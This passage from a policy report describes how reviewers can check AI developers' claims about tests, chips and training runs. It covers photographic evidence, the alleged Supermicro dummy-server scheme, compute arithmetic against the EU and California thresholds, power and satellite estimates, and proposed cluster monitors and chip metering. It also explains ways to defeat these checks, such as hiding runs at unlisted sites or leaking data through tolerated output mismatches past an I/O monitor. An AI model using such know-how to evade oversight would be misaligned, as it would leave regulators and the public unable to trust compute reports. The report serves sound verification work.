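Telling the developer which photographs to take is better still. Under the Verification Annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors can have the host country or the facility's staff take photographs for them. The inspectors decide whether each picture matches what they asked for, and the host has to retake it if it doesn't. Each side keeps a copy. The rule also requires equipment for instant prints.

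The Convention's rules for photographs are a good model for AI developers. The host takes the pictures and can keep unrelated secrets out of the frame, while the inspectors choose what to photograph and keep the pictures. The Convention also lets a host cover sensitive equipment during some inspections, and a developer could cover its network wiring if the reviewer records what was hidden. Governments accept these terms at plants with military and commercial secrets, so a developer would need a specific reason to refuse to let a reviewer keep a photograph of closed server cases.

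But chemical weapons inspectors are in the room and can compare the print with the scene, while a remote reviewer has only the print. Borrowing the rule therefore fixes poor framing and lack of custody but doesn't show that the scene is real.

### Staged equipment and the alleged dummy servers

A staged scene is the hardest deception to catch on camera, because the picture is genuine. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, from March 2026, describes what may be the largest example involving AI hardware. A Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 claimed to be buying the servers for itself, and that the defendants diverted massive quantities of them to China without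 the required licences.

The manufacturer is Supermicro, which isn't a defendant. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the company has acknowledged that the case concerns two employees and a contractor, and says they deceived it too. The three people charged are Wally Liaw, a co-founder; Steven Chang, who managed the company's Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker.

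The Justice Department says the defendants staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical copies, to make Supermicro's compliance staff think the real ones were still in Company-1's warehouses. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York adds in a footnote to its version of the announcement, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, that readers should treat every fact in it as an allegation.

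The details come mainly from press accounts of the indictment. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*, reports that Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" Supermicro auditor to do the first audit in 2024. For a stricter audit in August 2025, Sun allegedly planned for about 100 workers, forklift operators and a shuttle bus to set up the dummies. He later texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Gerut puts the number of dummies in the hundreds, not the thousands, and none of these accounts specifies how many of the 2,107 units were dummies.

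The August audit is also the closest known case to a review based on supplied images. Prosecutors allege that Sun gave photographs and videos of the staged servers to one of the auditors, who was "off-site enjoying entertainment" that Company-1 had paid for (Scannell, 2026, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*). If that's true, the pictures accurately showed what was in the warehouse, and no test for edited or generated images would have found anything wrong with them.

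In December 2025 the US Commerce Department sent an officer to check the servers in person. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker prepared some of the same dummies for the visit, loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer so they could move them. Gerut reports that Sun then allegedly introduced himself to the officer as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm.

Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, The Indian Express reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The plea makes it much more certain that a conspiracy existed, but it doesn't confirm every detail of the indictment. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that he is due in court on 3 May 2027 and that Chang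 is still at large.

The allegations don't quite show that dummies can fool people on site, so they don't justify dismissing video as hopeless. In August, one auditor allegedly wasn't at the warehouse. In December, a federal officer was there, but the Justice Department says only that the defendants staged the dummies "in an attempt to pass" the inspection, not that the officer believed them.

The allegations suggest that counting is a poor test. A person on site could have counted the 2,107 units as carefully as a person on a video call and learned just as little. Dummies that don't work would fail as soon as somebody plugged them in. If half of the units had been dummies, powering up five at random would have had about a 97% chance of finding at least one. A remote reviewer who asks for this test is therefore checking more than a visitor who only counts the boxes. The best check is a visitor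 asking for the same test in person, because they can also open the case and look inside.

Checking serial numbers might not have exposed the dummy servers. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* says that workers moved stickers from the real servers to the dummies, though the Justice Department's account doesn't say where the stickers came from. If they were genuine, every number would have matched the purchase records. The walkthrough therefore also compares the sticker with the serial number stored in the machine.

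False labels can disguise real chips as well as fake ones. In a separate case, prosecutors charged a New York man with hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. A reviewer checking that a hall contains no advanced chips therefore shouldn't rely on labels.

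Staging can also include false paperwork. Prosecutors allege that Chang helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. A reviewer could ask the landlord for the lease and check whether the building has enough power to run the servers.

The best footage in the case came from surveillance cameras, which recorded Sun and the broker working on the labels. EconoTimes dates one recording to 18 December, the day before the inspection. Reviewers of AI developers could do the same with little effort by asking for security-camera footage of a randomly chosen aisle from the two days before a walkthrough. A developer could refuse the request or edit the footage, but anyone staging equipment would have to deal with cameras that were already running when they arrived.

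### Old or borrowed footage

A developer might instead mislead with footage or photographs of a real, working hall. It could film the right building before selling half the servers, or send pictures of a hall that belongs to its cloud provider. This costs much less than staging because nobody has to build dummies.

The handwritten phrase is the main defence against old footage, because nobody could have filmed it before the reviewer made it up. But editing software can add a sheet of paper to an old video, so the reviewer should ask the employee to do something with the paper that is harder to fake, such as sliding it halfway behind a cable, or taping it to a server and walking around to the other side of the rack.

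A fresh phrase only dates the video, so the reviewer still needs the unbroken walk from outside to establish the location. To show that the developer controls the racks, an employee could log in to the machines and switch on their lights. This is fairly good evidence that the developer can operate the servers today, but it could be renting them briefly, so the reviewer should also ask for a contract or a few months of bills.

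### Generated and altered images

People are not very good at recognising AI-generated pictures. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), Thomas Roca and colleagues at Microsoft analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 people in an online quiz. The players were right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They did best on portraits and struggled with landscapes. Reviewers of data-centre pictures may do worse than 62%, because rows of identical server racks offer no faces to check for errors and image generators have improved since the study.

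Microsoft's own detection software scored above 95% on the quiz images. But detectors tend to do much worse on material unlike the examples their makers used. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, also from 2025, Nuria Chandra and colleagues collected fakes that had circulated online during 2024 and ran leading open-source detectors on them. A standard measure of the detectors' performance was 45% lower for images and 50% lower for video than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better than the open-source ones but worse than human forensic specialists.

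If fakes are rare, even software with a 95% success rate will flag more genuine photographs than fakes. Suppose developers send reviewers 1,000 photographs, of which 10 are fake, and the software correctly classifies 95% of the genuine ones and 95% of the fakes. It will flag nine or ten fakes and about 50 genuine photographs, so only about one in six of the flagged pictures is fake. A flag is a good reason to ask for the original file or a new photograph, but it is too weak to support an accusation. A picture that passes may still be fake, because it may have come from a generator that the detector wasn't trained on.

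Live video gives more protection, but only if the reviewer makes unexpected requests. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call in which all the other participants were fakes who looked like senior colleagues. The police thought the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance. Asking one of them to stand up and open the blinds would probably have exposed a recording.

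Generated video that responds to requests is harder to rule out. In August 2025 Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, a model that generates a scene the user can move around in as it plays. The company said that the scenes stayed consistent for only a few minutes, and that clear text usually appeared only when the user had put it in the initial description. The reviewer can test for these weaknesses by writing down ten serial numbers near the start of the tour, then returning to the same servers without warning an hour later and reading them again. Newer systems will probably keep scenes consistent for longer, so this check will get weaker with time.

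Most research on live fakes deals with faces and voices, and no published test appears to have measured how often reviewers would notice a generated tour of a data centre. For now, a deceptive developer would probably find it easier to stage real equipment or alter the labels in real footage than to generate a three-hour walkthrough. That may not last, because generating video is quickly getting easier. Reviewers are therefore safer relying on facts that a fake would have to get right, such as the manufacturer's serial numbers, than on their ability to spot visual flaws.

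### Signed image credentials

Another approach is to mark genuine pictures when they are taken. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for this. A camera that supports the standard attaches a signed record to each picture. The record contains a hash of the image and can include the device and the time. Editing software that supports the standard adds a signed entry describing what it changed.

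A reviewer who receives a signed photograph can check which camera or program signed it and whether anyone has altered it since. This makes the signature more reliable than ordinary metadata, which anyone can rewrite. If the photograph is retained, other people can also check the signature themselves instead of trusting the reviewer.

The signature doesn't show that the scene is genuine. If Sun had used such a camera in the warehouse, it would have correctly certified the photographs of dummy servers as unaltered. It would also certify a photograph of a generated image on a good screen. Some Sony cameras record depth information to detect photographs of screens, which are flat, unlike a server hall.

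A camera can also sign a picture it didn't take. In September 2025 a photographer found that Nikon's Z6III would do this if he combined the picture with another in the camera's multiple-exposure mode. Nikon suspended its image-authentication service and revoked the certificates. A missing signature doesn't show that a picture is fake, because most cameras don't sign pictures and many websites remove signatures.

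Still, a reviewer could reasonably require signed originals of any photographs taken for the review. The developer would need only one suitable camera, and a phrase chosen by the reviewer and visible in the photograph would show that it is recent even if the camera's clock is wrong.

### Honest but selective framing

An employee can give a misleading video tour without meaning to. They might show the newest hall because it's the tidiest and skip a locked room because they don't have the key. Every rack in the video would be real, but the reviewer still wouldn't know what was in the locked room.

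The floor plan is the best defence against rooms being left out of the video. As the employee walks, the reviewer marks off each room on the plan and asks what's behind every door the camera passes. For any room the employee can't open, the reviewer records the reason and either arranges another call or lists the room in the report as not seen. A camera that films in all directions makes it harder to leave something out by accident, although the developer may object that it also films the security desk.

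The timing of a walkthrough can also mislead. A console reading shows only what the machines were doing at that moment, and a developer that knows when the walkthrough will happen can pause any jobs it wants to hide. The reviewer can ask for the past month's readings, or schedule part of the walkthrough at a few hours' notice.

Video walkthroughs and supplied photographs show only the site where they were taken. A satellite image may show a second building across the road, and the reviewer can ask to see inside it. But if the developer rents another 4,096 chips from a cloud provider, those chips could be in any of dozens of buildings that don't carry the developer's name. The reviewer would need bills, contracts and full compute accounting to find them.

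## Checking claims about chips and training runs

Suppose a developer says it has 16,000 AI chips, used 4.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train its latest model, and did no other large training run this year. These claims need different evidence. A reviewer can check some of the chips on a video walkthrough. The size of the run also depends on how heavily the developer used the chips and for how long. The claim about other runs covers every chip the developer could have used, including rented ones.

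Much of the checking is arithmetic, which a reviewer can do as well remotely as in the data centre, but the numbers it requires are hard to get.

### Calculating the size of a run

Developers and regulators measure training runs in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. The basic formula is

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

The peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second, according to its manufacturer. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second when it works with 16-bit numbers. If the developer used 16,000 of them for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the calculation goes as follows:

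1. At peak speed, 16,000 chips perform 1.58 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second.
2. At 40% utilisation, they perform 6.33 × 10<sup>18</sup>.
3. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is about 4.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

The same chips would take about 183 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. To get there in 90 days, the developer would need about 32,500 chips.

Utilisation is the hardest input to check, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, equipment and software. About 50% is common for training.

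The number format matters just as much. An H100 can perform twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research organisation estimates the capacity of data centres, uses the 8-bit speed because Epoch believes most frontier training runs now use that format. Nvidia's data sheets normally give speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the calculations and doubles the advertised figure. Epoch believes most frontier runs don't use it.

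The table shows the result for 16,000 chips over 90 days, in units of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

| Utilisation | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers, using the sparsity figure by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.7 | 7.4 | 14.8 |
| 40% | 4.9 | 9.8 | 19.7 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 12.3 | 24.6 |

Even without the mistake in the last column, the highest figure is more than three times the lowest. So a reviewer who has confirmed the number of chips and the dates still knows only roughly the size of the run.

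Two honest engineers could also count the same run differently. To save time or memory, chips often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Baker and colleagues distinguish *model FLOP*, which excludes these repeated operations, from *hardware FLOP*, which includes them. The hardware count could easily be a third higher, so the written claim should specify which one it uses.

The reviewer can check the total with a calculation that doesn't involve chips. For the simplest kind of language model, which uses all its parameters (its adjustable numbers) on every token, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 16.4 trillion tokens, would need 6 × 500 billion × 16.4 trillion, or about 4.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

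The two calculations should roughly agree. But the developer supplies the inputs to both, and someone who knows the desired answer can choose a token count that produces it. The reviewer should therefore hold separate calls, asking the research team for the parameter and token counts and the data centre's operators for the chips and dates.

### Where the legal thresholds fall

These totals have legal consequences. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has "high impact capabilities", according to Ansari. Its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains.

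The run in our example is clearly over the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. With 16-bit numbers, the chips would pass the threshold after about 18 days, and the total for the full 90 days would stay below it only if utilisation were as low as 8%. The reviewer therefore needs only a rough estimate of utilisation to reach this finding.

The California threshold is much harder to apply here. If the developer used 8-bit numbers, the run would fall just below 10<sup>26</sup> at 40% utilisation and just above it at 41%. A reviewer who depends on the developer's estimate of utilisation could not tell these cases apart, so the accurate finding would be that the run was too close to the threshold to determine whether it crossed it.

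According to Orrick's summary, SB 53 also counts any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification of the model after the original run. Suppose the developer trained the model for 90 days with 16-bit numbers, then spent another 93 days on reinforcement learning with the same chips at the same rate. The claim that the original run took 4.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would be true, but the model would have reached the California threshold. A reviewer checking legal compliance therefore needs the model's whole training history, including which earlier model it started from.

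Either threshold could change. When Ansari wrote in April 2026, the EU figure was still 10<sup>25</sup>. Article 51(3) of the Act allows updates but has no formula for automatic ones, and some researchers have recommended raising the figure to 10<sup>26</sup>. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists California's law as Chapter 138 of the state's 2025 statutes. A finding should give the date of the legal text it relies on, because a later amendment could put the same run on the other side of the threshold.

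Ansari's more serious criticism is that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers' own reports of their compute. None has set up an independent technical way to check those figures or to find unreported training runs.

### Which records come from outsiders

A reviewer can still compare a developer's figures with records that other companies hold.

| Record | Who produces it | What it helps to check | What it can't settle |
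|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bill | The utility | How much energy a site used | What the energy was for |
| Purchase order | The developer, though the seller has a matching invoice and shipping record | How many chips the developer bought, and of what type | Whether it still has them, and how many it rents |
| Cloud invoice | The cloud provider | How many chips the developer rented, and for how long | What it did on other providers' chips or its own |
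| Scheduler log | The developer | Which jobs ran, when and on how many chips | Whether any jobs bypassed the scheduler |
| Training log | The developer | Utilisation and progress during one run | Whether there were other runs |

As with an outside laboratory's report, these records are most valuable when they reach the reviewer directly.

Cloud providers charge by the *chip-hour* (one chip for one hour), so their invoices are easy to compare with a declared run. The declared run in our example, 16,000 chips for 90 days, comes to 34.6 million chip-hours. If the provider confirms that it billed for 50 million, the remaining 15.4 million would be enough for another run of about 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than twice the EU threshold.

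The developer may have used those hours to answer customers' questions or run experiments that failed. To find out, the reviewer would need the scheduler log, which comes from the developer. In general, outsiders can establish how much computing a developer had available, but only the developer's records show what each job was.

According to Ansari, checks based on cloud providers' records are already feasible, because providers collect chip-hours, chip types and power draw for their own billing. But a developer can spread its work over several providers, and their records don't cover chips the developer owns. Software can also help classify jobs from signs such as power use and network traffic. In one set of experiments Ansari describes, it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested how well this works when a customer disguises a training run.

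### The power check

Electricity use can be used to roughly check the number of chips. If each H100 accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, then 16,000 chips draw about 22 megawatts. Bills usually list energy instead of power, so the reviewer would expect about 48 million kilowatt-hours over 90 days.

If the site's meter reads 45 megawatts, the developer has enough power for about 32,000 chips, or twice as many as it declared.

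The figure of 1.4 kilowatts is an assumption, so it's worth trying others. For servers that Nvidia doesn't make, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the computing equipment, then by 1.2 or 1.4, depending on who runs the site, to cover cooling and the rest of the building. Applied to the H100, which is rated at 700 watts, the same factors give roughly 1.5 to 1.7 kilowatts per chip. At that power, 45 megawatts would support about 26,000 to 31,000 chips, so 16,000 still looks too low.

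There could be an innocent explanation, such as another company's servers in the same building. The reading justifies asking the developer where the other 23 megawatts went, and the developer should be able to answer with a floor plan and more meter readings.

A power meter reading puts an upper limit on how much equipment could be running, which video and photographs can't do. If the meter for the whole site reads 22 megawatts, there isn't enough power for a second set of 16,000 chips working equally hard. The limit holds only if the meter covers the entire supply. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors may need to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, which a remote reviewer can't easily do.

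Calculating the number of operations (FLOP) from the electricity used is much harder. It means multiplying the energy used by the number of operations per unit of energy, which varies with the task, the number format, the temperature and the wear on the chip. Baker and colleagues mention that the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training run varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. That variation is small, but the difference between two kinds of job on the same chip can be large. Ansari found no published study of how often a power check would mistake other heavy computing for AI training.

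### Estimates from satellite images and permits

An outsider can estimate a site's power without the developer's help, as Epoch AI does for large data centres around the world. AI chips produce so much heat that most sites have rows of cooling units on the roof or beside the building, and a good satellite image shows the number of units and the fans on each. Epoch has compared the size and number of fans with the cooling capacity of hundreds of commercial products, so it can estimate how much heat the equipment removes. From that, it works out the power of the computers inside and then the number of chips.

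For example, a building at Google's data centre in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model estimated the towers' capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

Permits are a useful second source. Backup generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air quality permit, which may list the number of generators and the power of each. Local governments often publish these permits. However, a permit describes what a company planned to build, and the plan may have changed. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, Epoch had six sources, including permits, company statements and its own models. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

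Epoch is fairly open about its errors. Where it had another figure for comparison, its cooling model's estimates fell between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch had adjusted the model using the same comparison data. More broadly, Epoch estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and product specifications suggest that an error of a factor of two is possible. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

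Suppose the images suggest that our developer's computers use 20 megawatts. At 1.22 kilowatts per H100, excluding cooling, that gives about 16,400 chips. With an error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the true number could be from about 11,700 to 23,000. This estimate would support a claim of 16,000 chips and cast doubt on a claim of 5,000, but it couldn't distinguish 16,000 from 20,000. If Epoch had guessed the wrong type of chip, the range would be wider.

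Outsiders may also struggle to repeat the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch has published its method without explaining in detail how to analyse the images. A reviewer who relies on an Epoch estimate should therefore get the dated image and have a second person count the cooling units.

Satellites can observe a site without the developer's cooperation. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes an estimate, published in November 2026, that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Walkthroughs would probably not have produced this comparison.

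Satellites are much less useful for finding sites that nobody has mentioned. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30 to 79%. It warns that it may be missing many sites below 100 megawatts. The 32,500 H100s that could reach the California threshold in 90 days would need only about 46 megawatts, so a developer could do an undeclared run of that size at a site small enough for Epoch to miss. Some Amazon data centres hold tens of thousands of chips and have no obvious fans outside. Even when Epoch has studied a site closely, it often can't tell which company is using the chips.

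### Compute accounting

The checks described so far test a figure the developer has declared. Compute accounting, which Brundage and colleagues propose for the highest levels of confidence, is a way to find work the developer hasn't declared. If the declared work accounts for almost all the available computing capacity, the remainder was too small for another large run on those chips.

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, describe three ways to do this with sensors attached to the equipment:

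- **Assume that the declared work ran efficiently.** The reviewer counts the hours for which the chips were active and compares them with the hours an efficient developer would have needed.
- **Estimate the operations from physical measurements.** The reviewer uses readings such as power draw to estimate the total, and limits how many repeated operations the developer may claim.
- **Match the pattern.** The reviewer checks whether the chips' power use or data traffic rose and fell as it should have for the declared work.

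We can apply the efficiency method to our 16-bit example, where the chips were active for 34.6 million chip-hours. Suppose the reviewer thinks a competent developer could have reached 50% utilisation. The declared run of 4.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP should then have taken only 27.6 million chip-hours. The other 6.9 million could have supported a hidden run of 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is above the EU threshold.

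If the developer achieved only 40% utilisation, there was no hidden run and the reviewer has raised a false alarm. If the reviewer accepts 40% but the developer achieved 50%, the reviewer misses the hidden run. To rule out a hidden run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the reviewer would need to know the utilisation to within about eight percentage points. For a developer with 160,000 chips, that margin shrinks to less than one point. The method therefore works worst for the largest developers, whose undeclared runs would matter most.

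To reduce false alarms, Baker and colleagues suggest that the reviewer could help an honest developer run its work more efficiently. They also suggest combining the efficiency method with pattern matching, since a software change that raised utilisation might alter the power pattern. But a developer might be able to fit a job into fewer chip-hours while keeping the expected power pattern, and nobody yet knows how practical this is.

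None of these technical methods is ready to use with small margins of error. Someone would have to design suitable sensors or find existing ones, and the most precise version could require a sensor for every chip. Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to get around the methods until much more research is done. Their working paper had not gone through formal peer review.

However, they designed their methods to work even if a government, its chipmakers and its cloud providers all conspire to deceive an inspector, which is a harder problem than reviewing one company. A company's reviewer can usually trust the cloud provider's invoice, and can also ask for readings from the counters built into H100s, which Ansari notes already track operations. Chipmakers designed these counters to find faults, and software can alter the readings, so they are more useful for ruling out honest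 mistakes than fraud.

### Why a negative claim needs every site

Reviewers need a complete record to check the claim that the developer did no other large run, as they do for the claim that there were no other hacking tests. For runs, the record must cover every site. Baker and colleagues divide the job into four parts: checking that the declared work is described accurately, that it follows the rules, that nothing else ran in known data centres, and that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

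A failure in any one part can defeat the whole check, because a developer that cheats will do so where it's least likely to get caught. Suppose a reviewer has a 95% chance of detecting an undeclared run at the sites on the developer's list, and a 20% chance of discovering a site that isn't on it. A careful developer would hide the run at an unlisted site, so the chance of catching it is about 20%, even with better sensors at the listed sites.

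The reviewer also has to add up the computation done at every site. A developer could perform 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations of one training run in each of two data centres, for a total of 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Reviewers who check the sites separately, or who work for different cloud providers, could each truthfully report that they found no run above the threshold.

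Lists of chip purchases, cloud contracts and leases can help to find sites missing from a developer's account, as can satellite images and financial audits. Baker and colleagues treat audits, images and suppliers' records only as supplements, because a determined developer could evade each of them. They put more weight on the people involved. To hide a large run, a company would have to keep many of them quiet. The published credits for OpenAI's GPT-4 list 287 contributors, and those for Google's Gemini list 1,254, not counting most of the staff who build and maintain data centres.

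A developer could already show its full list of sites and training runs to the employees who would know of others, and let them contact the remote reviewer in private. METR used a similar method when it asked Anthropic to let staff read the company's written answers. This check is cheap and needs no new hardware. But a small, loyal team could still hide a site or training run, and Baker and colleagues expect such teams to get smaller as AI takes over more of the work.

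Without a complete list of sites, the reviewer can make a narrower claim, for example that three named data centres could not have hosted an undeclared run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP between January and June. This is still useful as long as nobody shortens it to "no undeclared runs".

### Recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster

One proposal from 2026 would give a reviewer far better evidence about a known site. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device that would sit on every data cable between a cluster of chips and the outside world. It would work like this:

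1. The device hashes all the data that passes in either direction, in small batches.
2. It sends the hashes to the reviewer and nothing else. The developer can watch that connection to make sure.
3. The developer stores the data itself.
4. Later, the reviewer picks some of the hashes at random. The developer sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it produces the same traffic, without showing the data to the reviewer.

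The reviewer would therefore keep a fingerprint of everything that crossed the boundary without holding the data itself. The developer could leave messages out of a hash tree it built itself, but it couldn't leave a message that passed through the device out of this record.

The reviewer wouldn't need to check much of the traffic. If the developer had misreported 0.1% of the records, checking 3,200 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the misreported ones. But the developer would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year for a cluster of 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate, on about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. They describe this as a pessimistic upper limit, and say the drives would be less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

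If it worked, the device would show that the cluster's traffic matched the declared work, and that the results of undeclared work hadn't left through the monitored cables in large amounts. It wouldn't directly show that no undeclared work took place, because a developer could train a model in secret and leave it inside the cluster. Ruling that out would also require measuring how busy the chips were, which raises the problem of utilisation again.

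Nobody has built the device, but Cankaya and colleagues have a detailed design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 billion. They argue that the main components are already on sale and that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. That seems plausible for a demonstration with one server, but it wouldn't show how the device would perform at full scale or against a developer trying to defeat it.

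The design also has a large known gap. Tiny differences in the chips' arithmetic can change the words an AI model chooses, so the checking facility has to tolerate small mismatches. A developer could use that tolerance to hide information in ordinary-looking answers to customers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days. Making the models' output exactly repeatable would close most of the gap, and some AI software can already do that under fixed conditions.

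Somebody would also have to guard the building against other ways of getting data out, such as a radio transmitter. The device can't detect a second data centre, a problem that Cankaya and colleagues leave outside the scope of their work.

### Counting operations inside the chip

Other researchers want the chips themselves to produce the evidence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler processor that can observe everything going in and out. The second processor would sign statements about what the chip had done, much as secure enclaves can certify a safety test. These processors could combine their records across chips to prove that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the actual number.

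This would suit the California threshold well. The developer could keep its exact figure secret, and the reviewer wouldn't have to guess the utilisation, because the processors would count the operations directly. The processors could also certify that nobody had ever trained a model above the threshold on a particular set of chips.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is possible, but acknowledge that several technical problems remain and early versions might be less secure. Ansari found no working prototypes of this kind of metering. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and another four years to get it into enough data centres.

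Older chips would remain a problem even then. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so companies would probably keep using many of the chips they have. A developer could have perfect records from its new chips and still carry out an undeclared training run on 16,000 old ones.

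## What a regulator, a court or the public can rely on

After a review ends, other people will want to use its result. Suppose that on 12 June an employee shared a screen and showed a reviewer the log of a test in which the model solved 17 of 50 hacking tasks, below the threshold of 20. The reviewer took notes but kept no copy. The developer wants to quote the review in a press release. An auditor wants to rely on it for an opinion about the whole safety framework, a regulator is considering a fine, and a company that suffered a cyberattack is suing the developer.

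| Use | What it requires | Is one viewing on a screen enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Wording that goes no further than the evidence | Yes, if the statement explains how the reviewer saw the log |
| Auditor's opinion | Enough reliable evidence for the whole claim | Rarely, without tests or confirmation from outside |
| Regulator's decision | Evidence that the regulator holds and the company can contest | No, but it tells the regulator what to ask for |
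| Court case | Evidence that the rules admit and that persuades a judge or jury | Sometimes, mainly if the log has since disappeared |

The public sets the lowest formal standard for evidence but is the easiest to mislead. In court, a lawyer can ask the reviewer who chose the log and how long it stayed on the screen, but someone reading a press release can't, so the report has to include the answers.

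### Wording for four grades of support

The simplest way to do this is to give every statement in the report one of four grades and use the same wording each time.

| Grade | Model wording |
|---|---|
| **Seen and tested by the reviewer** | "We chose ten of the 50 tasks at random and ran them on the released model. It solved three, the same three that the developer's log marks as solved." |
| **Seen on screen only** | "On 12 June an employee showed us, over a shared screen, a log that gives a score of 17. The developer chose the log. We took notes but kept no copy, and we did not test whether the log is accurate." |
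| **Stated by the developer** | "The developer told us in writing that it ran the test only once. We did not confirm this." |
| **Not available** | "We asked for a list of all test runs. The developer declined to provide one, so we reach no conclusion about whether there were others." |

Words like "verified" and "confirmed" belong only in the top row. The second row covers a wide range, from a single page that an employee opened to a ticket that the reviewer picked at random and traced through three systems. The report should therefore also include how the reviewer reached the record and whether the developer had committed to a hash of it.

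The meaning of the last row depends on whether the developer refused to show a record, lost it, or never made it. If the developer refused, the record's contents remain unknown. If nobody recorded the head of safety's approval, that omission may itself have broken the developer's framework.

A finding also needs an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. For the hacking test, the report could say that the finding applies to one version of the model with the filters in place on 12 June, and lapses if the developer trains the model further or loosens the filters.

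Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. Both versions should include the grades. If the summary omits the words "over a shared screen", the finding will look stronger to the public than it does to the board.

### Rewriting an overclaim

A reviewer who wants to be helpful might write:

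> "We independently verified that the developer complied with its safety framework and that its model is safe to release."

Almost every part of this goes too far. The reviewer looked at a log, which isn't verification. One test is only part of the framework, and a low score on it doesn't make a model safe. "Its model" also hides the question of which version the developer tested. Suppose the reviewer's notes show that the log was for version 4.2.1, while the deployment record lists version 4.2.3. An accurate version would be:

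> "On 12 June, over a shared screen, we saw a log in which version 4.2.1 solved 17 of 50 hacking tasks, below the framework's threshold of 20. The developer chose the log, and we kept no copy. The developer told us it ran the test only once, but declined to list its test runs. A deployment record that we also saw on screen shows that customers received version 4.2.3. We saw no test of that version. We therefore cannot say whether the developer complied with its framework."

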